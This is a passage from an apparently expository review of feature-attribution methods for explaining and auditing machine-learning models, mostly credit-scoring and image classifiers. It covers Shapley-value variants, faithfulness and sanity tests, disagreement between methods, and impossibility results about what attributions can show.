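Sundararajan and Najmi had already pointed out this problem in 2019 and, according to Janzing and colleagues, also raised an objection that applies to both versions. Suppose a score is *x*₁ + *x*₂, each feature is either 1 or 2, and an applicant has 2 for both. If 90% of people have *x*₁ = 2 but only 50% have *x*₂ = 2, her features get attributions of 0.1 and 0.5, even though the model treats them identically and she has the same value for each. Relative to a single baseline of (1, 1), both would get 1. Janzing and colleagues reply that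 the more unusual value does more to explain why she differs from the average, which is a good answer if that is the difference the reader wants explained.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". The interventional version, like permutation importance, runs the model on data describing people who could not exist. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate against real people but not on KernelSHAP's artificial inputs. The conditional version avoids impossible inputs, but it requires a model of how all the features depend on one another, and adding a redundant feature changes its results.

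Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) summarises the usual rule, which is to use the interventional version to explain the model and the conditional one to explore relationships in the data. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues adds that linear regression has the same difficulty, since very different coefficients can predict equally well when features are correlated.

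This position fits the postcode case, where the two versions measured different things. It does not fix the practical defects that Kumar and colleagues describe, and it helps an auditor only if the audited party discloses which version it used. A lender that reports an interventional value of 0 for ethnicity as proof of equal treatment has used the wrong version for that claim.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to combine the interventional and conditional versions by splitting the Shapley value so that users can see both the model's behaviour and the dependence between features. It recommends the interventional version for loan applicants who want to know which features directly improve their chances.

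Others use causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders that put causes before their effects. If an auditor in the postcode case judges that ethnicity influences where people live, ethnicity always comes before postcode, so ethnicity gets −10 and postcode gets 0. Ethnicity's contribution can therefore be 0, −5 or −10 for the same model and applicant. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation, and Chen and colleagues note that the causal relationships are unknown in the vast majority of applications.

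### The Bank of England staff experiment

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, who review models at the Bank of England, published an experiment on correlated features in Bank Underground, the Bank's staff blog. Posts there do not necessarily reflect the Bank's views.

Cickovic and Serafino generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, a pattern they consider typical of credit-risk and economic data. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise.

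On each dataset, they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model (a sum of many small trees) and a neural network. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots (which show how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies). They compared each ranking with the order of the coefficients used to generate the data, and repeated the procedure 500 times.

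They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For ten features, swapping the first and fifth lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.81, and swapping the first and eighth instead lowers it to 0.41.

With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 for the top ten features, results varied much more between repetitions, and some runs had negative agreement. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no true importance rose into the top ranks. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods become unreliable under realistic conditions.

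That conclusion combines two possible failures, because the attributions were compared with the formula that generated the data, not with the behaviour of the trained models. Suppose the outcome depends only on income, and rent is closely correlated with income. A random forest usually considers only some of the features at each split, so it will use rent when income is not among them. A high attribution for rent would then be wrong about the outcome but right about the forest. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes the general point that importance scores from inaccurate models need not reflect the process that generated the data.

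A simple calculation suggests that much of the fall in agreement comes from the trained models. Suppose a model had learned the generating formula exactly and all features had the same distribution. Interventional SHAP would give each feature its weight times its distance from the average. Permutation importance would be proportional to the squared weight, and the slope of each partial dependence plot would equal the weight. None of these depends on the correlations, so all three methods would rank the features correctly. Correlation can therefore reduce these methods' agreement only if the models learned something other than the formula, or because of computational choices such as using a conditional version of SHAP or too few samples.

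The attribution methods may still be partly at fault. A trained model may rely on the wrong features for real applicants, or it may differ from the formula only for unrealistic combinations that these methods create. In the second case, the attribution is misleading about the decisions the model makes in practice. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the rankings with the trained models' responses to realistic changes in the inputs.

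Linear regression is a partial check because it has the same form as the true formula. With 50,000 rows and noise with the same variance as a single feature, a coefficient's typical error is about 0.004 if the features are independent, and still only about 0.014 if the other features predict 90% of that feature's variation. A large fall for linear regression would therefore suggest much noisier data or nearly equal coefficients.

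The experiment is strong evidence against using attributions to learn what drives an outcome, such as why borrowers default, but weaker evidence about whether attributions describe the model, which is what an auditor usually needs to know.

### Grouping correlated features

Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional and causal versions of SHAP too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use. They recommend mapping the correlations, sorting the features into groups such as credit behaviour or demographics, and reporting one attribution per group.

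A Shapley calculation can treat a group of features as a single player, so that its features are either all present or all missing. If postcode and ethnicity form a group, the group gets −10 in both the interventional and the conditional versions. More generally, the two versions agree whenever the groups are independent of one another, even if the features within each group are not. Grouping also reduces computation. Thirty features in six groups give only 64 combinations of groups, few enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly.

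Adding up the attributions of correlated features afterwards is not the same as grouping the features from the start. Suppose a lender deducts 12 points from applicants who have both a missed payment and a certain postcode. The two are unrelated and rare, so knowing only one barely changes the expected score. For an applicant with both, conditional Shapley values give each feature about −6. If the lender also lists the applicant's branch, which matches the postcode exactly, the missed payment gets about −8, and postcode and branch get about −2 each. Location then totals about −4 instead of −6, so adding the branch shifts a third of location's share to the missed payment. If postcode and branch are grouped from the start, location gets about −6 whether or not the branch is listed.

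Grouping postcode and ethnicity gives a combined value of −10 but doesn't show which of them the model uses. Choosing the groups can also be difficult, and Cickovic and Serafino say it can become a research task in itself when many features are correlated.

Effects within a group can also cancel out. If a lender groups postcode with years at the current address, a 10-point penalty for the postcode and a 10-point bonus for a long stay give a group attribution of 0. An auditor should therefore choose the groups before seeing any results, and should also test sensitive features and their likely proxies by changing them one at a time and together.

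## Testing whether an attribution is faithful and stable

The Bank of England staff experiment did not directly test faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution describes what the model does. Stability and agreement are easier to measure. An attribution is stable if it changes little when something unimportant changes, such as the random seed or a tiny detail of the input. Attributions agree if different methods or programs give similar scores for the same prediction.

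An attribution can have any one of these properties without the others. Near the lender's income cap, the gradient for income is 1 for an applicant who earns 49.9 and 0 for one who earns 50.1. Both gradients correctly describe the model's sensitivity, but they are unstable, and they disagree with income's contribution relative to the average applicant, which is about +20 for both. A chart that showed +10 for income and 0 for debt for every applicant would be stable, but it would be wrong about debt and would disagree with the other methods. Two LIME programs that share a seed and draw only a few samples produce attributions that agree, but a new seed can change both attributions, and an unlucky draw makes both wrong.

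### Competing definitions of faithfulness

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes to the input. The scores must predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way.

The result of a faithfulness test depends on which input changes it uses. For *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 1), where removing a feature sets it to 0, occlusion gives each feature a score of 0, and each Shapley value is 0.5. Removing one feature leaves the output unchanged, as occlusion predicts, but removing both lowers it by 1, as the Shapley values predict. Infidelity, a common measure, averages the squared gap between predicted and actual changes in output. Over single removals, it is 0 for occlusion and 0.25 for the Shapley values, but for the joint removal it is 1 for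 occlusion and 0 for the Shapley values.

Two other measures use only the *k* features with the highest scores. Sarpong and Commey credit them to DeYoung and colleagues:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top *k*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(only the top *k*)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count as faithful. Suppose an attribution puts *x*₁ first, *k* is 1 and removed features become 0:

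| Model at (1, 1) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| max(*x*₁, *x*₂) | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |
| *x*₁ × *x*₂ | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency as competing criteria for faithfulness and reports that they disagree. The same choice of feature can get the best score on one measure and the worst on another. Some researchers also use completeness to test faithfulness, but Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to satisfy completeness pass this test trivially.

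### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing attribution methods by erasing what the model has learned. If a heat map looks the same afterwards, it cannot have depended on that learning.

The first test replaced a network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down to the input. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Both tests compared the maps before and after the change using several measures, including rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images.

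| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map stays the same (fail) |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The signs change, but the object's outline remains (mixed) |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. In the mixed cases, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but the correlation of the absolute values stayed high. A viewer could still make out a bird in the Integrated Gradients map after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which uses no model, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

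In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the result depends on the task. In a standard picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. An untrained network may respond to it too, so a correct map for the trained network could resemble the map for the untrained one. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network. The evidence is mainly example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

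Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the measurement as well. One factor in SSIM is roughly

(2 × covariance + *C*) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + *C*)

where *C* is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The test therefore favours noisy methods, and raw gradients are noisy. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradients when they randomised the model, but clearly better when they covered parts of the image with blurred patches and checked whether the scores predicted the effect.

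They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers of a network are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so the lake should score zero before and after the randomisation. This argument does not apply when the lower layers are random too, but guided backpropagation maps barely changed even then.

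As Yona and Greenfeld themselves say, these objections don't undermine the basic idea that a method is useless for explaining a model it ignores. Failing the test is a warning about a method on a particular task and architecture, but because noise also passes, a pass is only weak evidence. An auditor using the test should run it on the audited model and its own data, which requires white-box access.

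Recent papers still use the test but measure similarity more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. In its experiment, LIME and KernelSHAP produced blank maps for a fully randomised network because the output no longer depended on the image. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests the built-in explanation of a medical image classifier, shows that the result can depend on the similarity measure. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 (1 means the maps are proportional), which looks like a clear failure. But the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which looks like a pass.

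### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves test an attribution without changing the model. To draw a deletion curve, a tester replaces features with baseline values one at a time, from highest-scoring to lowest, and plots the model's output after each step. A rapid fall, which gives a small area under the curve, counts as a good result. An insertion curve starts with every feature at its baseline value and restores the features in the same order, so a rapid rise is good. With 30 features, each curve takes 31 queries, which a black-box auditor can usually make.

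The baseline can decide which attribution wins. Suppose one method ranks the refused applicant's income first and another ranks her debt first:

| Baseline | Scores when income goes first | Scores when debt goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Income 30, debts 5 | 34, 14, 20 | 34, 40, 20 |
| Income 60, debts 10 | 34, 34, 30 | 34, 30, 30 |

The method that ranks income first has the better deletion curve when the average applicant is the baseline, but the method that ranks debt first does better with the other baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues more generally that the ranking of attribution methods on both curves is highly sensitive to the baseline. An audited party that reports a good deletion score should therefore disclose the baseline used for the test as well as the one used for the attribution.

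### Removing features and retraining

Deletion also produces inputs unlike any in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour and measured the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier:

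| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, same network | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, network retrained on such images | 63.53% |

A retrained network could still classify most of the images from the remaining pixels, so most of the collapse came from the images' unfamiliar look.

Their alternative, remove and retrain (ROAR), has three steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
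2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy.

A larger fall in accuracy means that the attribution found more useful pixels. Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information. They ranked those four last, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

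They then tested 18 attribution methods and variants on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than removing pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did not help. Two related methods, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did much better than random removal.

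*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later found a similar weakness on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. With Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did well, possibly because its maps are smooth. When the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, its result rose to about Grad-CAM's level. A retrained network can often infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing object, so ROAR may partly measure whether a map's high scores are close together.

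*GANMEX* (2020) raises the usual objection to retraining, that it measures which features are informative in the dataset rather than which a particular model uses. If the lender's model used postcode but not the matching branch, a retrained model could use the branch instead, and ROAR would rate postcode as unimportant.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original and that redundant features can hide each other. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original model used the removed features, and that a sharp fall at a later stage can reveal redundancy. If accuracy does not fall, however, an auditor learns little about the original model.

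### Planted shortcuts

Another approach is to train a model so that the features it depends on are known in advance. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so a network could recognise this group by the tag.

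To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of those images to the shortcut's class, and as clean if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every shortcut and class. An auditor who already suspects a tag can run the same check with black-box access and without an attribution.

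They computed maps with gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared them using SSIM. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the four methods for the tag:

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, with a map showing only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
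| Clean network's map of a tagged image, with a map showing only the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Faulty and clean networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |

The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dogs, the plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the clean network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). An auditor could not have told from a highlighted tag which network was faulty. For the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

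The bottom row concerns an auditor who does not know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this auditor. The values alone support that conclusion less clearly, since those for hand X-rays were between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the four methods, which means the two networks' maps differed considerably. But an auditor rarely has a clean copy of the model for comparison, and a map of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag.

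### Whether people find shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people notice a faulty model. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about possible shortcuts and others did not. The median ratings for the faulty models were:

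| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Only the participants who both knew about shortcuts and had access to TCAV rejected the faulty models.

SmoothGrad had some effect. Uninformed participants gave clean models a median rating of 4 and faulty models a median of 3, which was also a point lower than the rating faulty models got from participants who saw no explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an auditor who becomes slightly less confident in a model without knowing why has not found a fault.

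Other evidence on the usefulness of attributions is mixed. Adebayo and colleagues cite the case in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, a shortcut that was plainly visible in the photographs. They also cite a large 2021 user study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which attributions helped people no more than showing them the most similar training images.

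*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more favourable view, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. A high score would show that explanations contain information about a shortcut, but user studies are still needed to show that people can recognise it.

An auditor's choice of inputs matters at least as much as the choice of attribution method. X-rays from several hospitals are more likely to include a tag that a model could use as a shortcut than a thousand X-rays from one hospital. To check a suspected shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise using inputs that contain it and computing the attribution for the class that the shortcut points to.

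### Small changes and retrained models

Smilkov and colleagues found that changing an image in ways people could not see could sharply change a pixel's derivative. Other researchers have changed saliency maps on purpose. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a test by Kindermans and colleagues that shifts the input data without affecting the model's behaviour, so any change in the attribution is unwanted. Integrated Gradients with an all-zeros baseline would fail this test if the lender switched to storing incomes as the amount above 20.

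However, an attribution can be unstable and still be faithful. If a lender approves applicants with debts of up to 7 and refuses everyone else, two nearly identical applicants can get different decisions, and faithful explanations of those decisions should differ too. An auditor should therefore check whether the model's behaviour changed along with the attribution.

Retraining can reorder the scores even when the new model is equally accurate. Suppose a lender wants to predict an outcome that depends on income with a weight of 0.6, rent with a weight of 0.4, and random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Both features have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. If the lender fits a linear regression to 1,000 applicants, rent gets the larger weight about 31% of the time. If the features were uncorrelated, this would happen about 1% of the time. Two models fitted to different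 samples of 1,000 applicants would rank income and rent in opposite orders about 43% of the time, although each model's average squared error would be within 1% of the lowest possible.

When retraining changes how an attribution method ranks a model's features, the old and new rankings could each be faithful to their own version of the model. An auditor therefore needs to know which version an attribution describes, and should repeat the analysis after the lender retrains the model. If the lender's main reason for refusing an applicant changes from income to rent after routine retraining, the reason depends more on the version of the model than on the applicant.

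### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and whether each contribution was positive or negative. All but one thought the attribution values were not directly comparable between methods.

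From these answers, Krishna and colleagues developed six measures of agreement. Suppose one method's top three features for an applicant are debt (−), income (+) and age (+), in that order, and another's are debt (−), age (−) and income (+):

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both lists | 3 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 1 of 3 |
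| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and sign | 1 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2 of 3 |

A vendor could therefore report complete agreement on features even though the methods disagree about whether the applicant's age helped or hurt her.

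Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For a neural network trained on a seven-feature dataset from COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same large regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

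Much of this disagreement seems to arise because the methods measure different things. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients measure contributions relative to a baseline. On the COMPAS data, the methods within each pair agreed strongly with each other but disagreed strongly with those in the other pair. Sampling error cannot explain this pattern, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the attributions settled.

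Some disagreement may still reflect error. Krishna and colleagues found that methods tended to disagree more on complex models. They suggest that such models are harder to approximate, so each method may make different errors. One of their interviewees had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal. Both could be right if they used different baselines or treated the other features differently. But if both are meant to show the effect of removing the bankruptcy and changing nothing else, at least one is wrong, and a single query to the model can show which.

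In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was one of the two methods, participants chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third were about whether the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky in an audit, because it favours explanations that show the model working as expected.

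Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This could spare users some confusion, but an auditor cannot treat the agreement as independent confirmation, because the developer has trained the model to produce it.

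## What attributions provably cannot show

A theorem can show that every method of a certain kind has the same limit, which better software cannot remove. A failed faithfulness test is weaker evidence, because the failure may be due to one method, baseline or dataset. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves such a theorem about using attributions to infer what a model would output if someone changed a feature.

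### Two lenders with the same attribution

Suppose two lenders each add points for income to points for debt. They treat debt identically but income differently, and between the incomes in this table the points change in a straight line:

| Income | Points at lender A | Points at lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 55 | 45 | 55 |
| 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 65 | 55 | 45 |

An applicant earns 60, and the baseline is an income of 30. Lenders A and B both give 50 points for her income and 30 for the baseline, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both attribute 50 − 30 = +20 points to income. A raise of 5 would add 5 points at lender A and subtract 5 at lender B, so she can't tell from the +20 whether a raise would help.

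The reverse is also possible. If lender A gave 80 points for an income of 30, the applicant's attribution would drop to −30, even though nothing would change for anyone earning between 55 and 65.

The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues constructs pairs of models like these. It has four premises:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a feature's attribution is then its own function's value for the applicant minus that function's average over the baseline. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP meet this condition.
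2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs can do this at a moderate size.
3. The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, which leaves room to adjust the average. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside is enough.
4. The user sees only the attribution.

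The user tests a hypothesis, such as "a raise would increase the score", and rejects it with a probability that depends on the attribution. Specificity is the probability that she correctly keeps the hypothesis, in the worst case over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity, which here has nothing to do with slopes, is the probability that she correctly rejects it, in the worst case over all models for which the alternative is true. The theorem is:

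specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose she rejects the hypothesis with probability *p* when she sees +20. She is then right about lender A with probability 1 − *p* and right about lender B with probability *p*, so her specificity is at most 1 − *p* and her sensitivity at most *p*. She could do exactly as well without any attribution by rejecting at random with probability *p*.

People do draw the inference that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on overall survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values could not establish this conclusion, though it may still be correct.

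### A quadratic example

Attributions can mislead the user even when the model is not contrived. Take *f*(*x*) = *x*² − *x* at *x* = 1, with a baseline distribution in which *x* has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The output at *x* = 1 is 0, and the average output over the baseline is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. Because *x* is the only feature, completeness gives it the whole difference, −0.75. But the slope at *x* = 1 is 2*x* − 1 = +1, and raising *x* to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11. The negative attribution correctly shows that the output is below average, but a user who lowered *x* slightly to raise the output would reduce it instead.

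A worst-case bound can hold even if such models are rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the family *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. They proved that under similar baselines the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For *n* = 2 and the baseline above, the attribution is 0.25*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. Their signs differ when *a* is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. Always guessing that the slope is negative would give almost exactly the same error rate.

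For the same family, a user with enough background knowledge could recover the whole model from the attribution. A user who knew the baseline, and knew that the model had the form *ax*² − *x*, could solve −0.75 = 0.25*a* − 1 to get *a* = 1, and from that the slope of +1.

### Experiments on trained networks

The theorem covers every function a network could represent, including many that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs in practice by training small networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and standard convolutional networks on three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). They trained ten networks per dataset from different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 test examples on each.

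To find the correct answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output at 20 points. For recourse, they checked whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more with the feature than it did in 80% of comparison cases.

| Method | Tabular data | Images |
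|---|---|---|
| SHAP, Integrated Gradients | Near random guessing in almost all tests | Near random guessing |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | Much better than guessing on some tasks, no better on others | Near random guessing |

Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum rather than its average, but with either baseline it often did about as well as guessing.

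These results make it hard to argue that the theorem matters only for unusual functions. They are weaker evidence about how the methods compare, because the tests used changes of up to 10%, which are close to the very small changes whose effects gradients measure. The version of LIME tested was also close to a smoothed gradient, since it fitted a linear model to copies of the input with a little random noise added. On images, SHAP hid whole blocks of pixels, so it was unlikely to capture the effect of a single pixel. None of the tests measured how well SHAP or Integrated Gradients divide the difference from a baseline output among the input features, which is what they are designed to do.

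### How far the premises hold in an audit

Switching to another method that satisfies the usual axioms is unlikely to help. For a sum of one-feature functions, all complete and linear methods give the same numbers, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows formally that methods satisfying the standard axioms tend to give similar attributions in general. Some methods outside the theorem have the same problem. Occlusion is not complete, but it also gives +20 at both lenders if it replaces the applicant's income with 30. Conditional Shapley values can give credit to an unused feature, so they are not linear in the required sense. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them but leave the proof to future work. When the features are independent, conditional and interventional values are equal, so the existing argument applies.

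The gradient does distinguish the two lenders, since it is +1 at lender A and −1 at lender B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the gradient exists, it correctly separates sensitive from insensitive features for small enough changes. How small the changes must be depends on the model. At the original lender, the gradient for income is 1 for an applicant who earns 49.9, but a raise of 5 adds only 0.1 points because her score reaches the cap.

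An auditor can also move the baseline into the neighbourhood. With a baseline income of 59, the attribution is 50 − 49 = +1 at lender A and 50 − 51 = −1 at lender B. This works because the attribution is now the difference between two nearby scores, which the auditor could have calculated without an attribution method.

Seeing the applicant's score as well as the attribution would not help the auditor, because both lenders give her 50 points for income. Attributions for several similar applicants would help, because they again let the auditor compare outputs at nearby points. With the baseline at 30, the attributions for incomes of 58 and 62 are +18 and +22 at lender A, but +22 and +18 at lender B.

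### Restricting the class of models

The remaining premise is the rich class of models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with all models in a known class that give the applicant her actual prediction, then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set *F* can match random labels:

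*R*ₙ(*F*) = average of max over *f* in *F* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ)

Here the *x*ᵢ are *n* randomly drawn people, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

If the model is linear, its prediction and gradient together determine it. If the model may also have tiny wiggles, the gradient is no longer informative. A small change very close to the applicant can make any model with the right prediction match the gradient, without changing its output for anyone in the sample. The set of possible models could then match random labels as well as it could before the gradient was known.

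| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with small gradients and low curvature |
| SHAP | Any decision tree | A decision tree of small depth |
| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function | A function whose output changes no faster than a known rate |

If a model's curvature is limited, its gradient can bound the effect of a larger change in an input. Suppose an applicant's score has a gradient of 1 point per £1,000 of income, and the lender guarantees that this gradient changes by at most 0.1 for each £1,000 of income. A raise of £5,000 must then add between 3.75 and 6.25 points. Without the guarantee, the gradient does not bound the effect of that raise.

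Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are meaningless unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant. This conclusion is convincing when an explanation has to serve as proof, but too strong when an auditor only uses the explanation to decide which inputs to test. Their criterion is also demanding, because an explanation can rule out some models without lowering the complexity of the remaining set.

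A developer's assertion helps only if the auditor has reason to believe it. With white-box access, an auditor can easily confirm model size or tree depth, but a limit on how fast a large network's output can change is much harder to verify.

### Asking the model directly

For a well-defined question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any raise of up to £5,000 would change an applicant's score by at least 1 point, and knows that the score changes by no more than 1 point per £1,000. She tries *n* random raises and reports an effect if the score ever changes. She never reports an effect where there is none, so her specificity is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues give the sensitivity as:

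sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change that matters (1 point), *L* is the fastest rate of change (1 point per £1,000) and δ is the size of the range (£5,000). Five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

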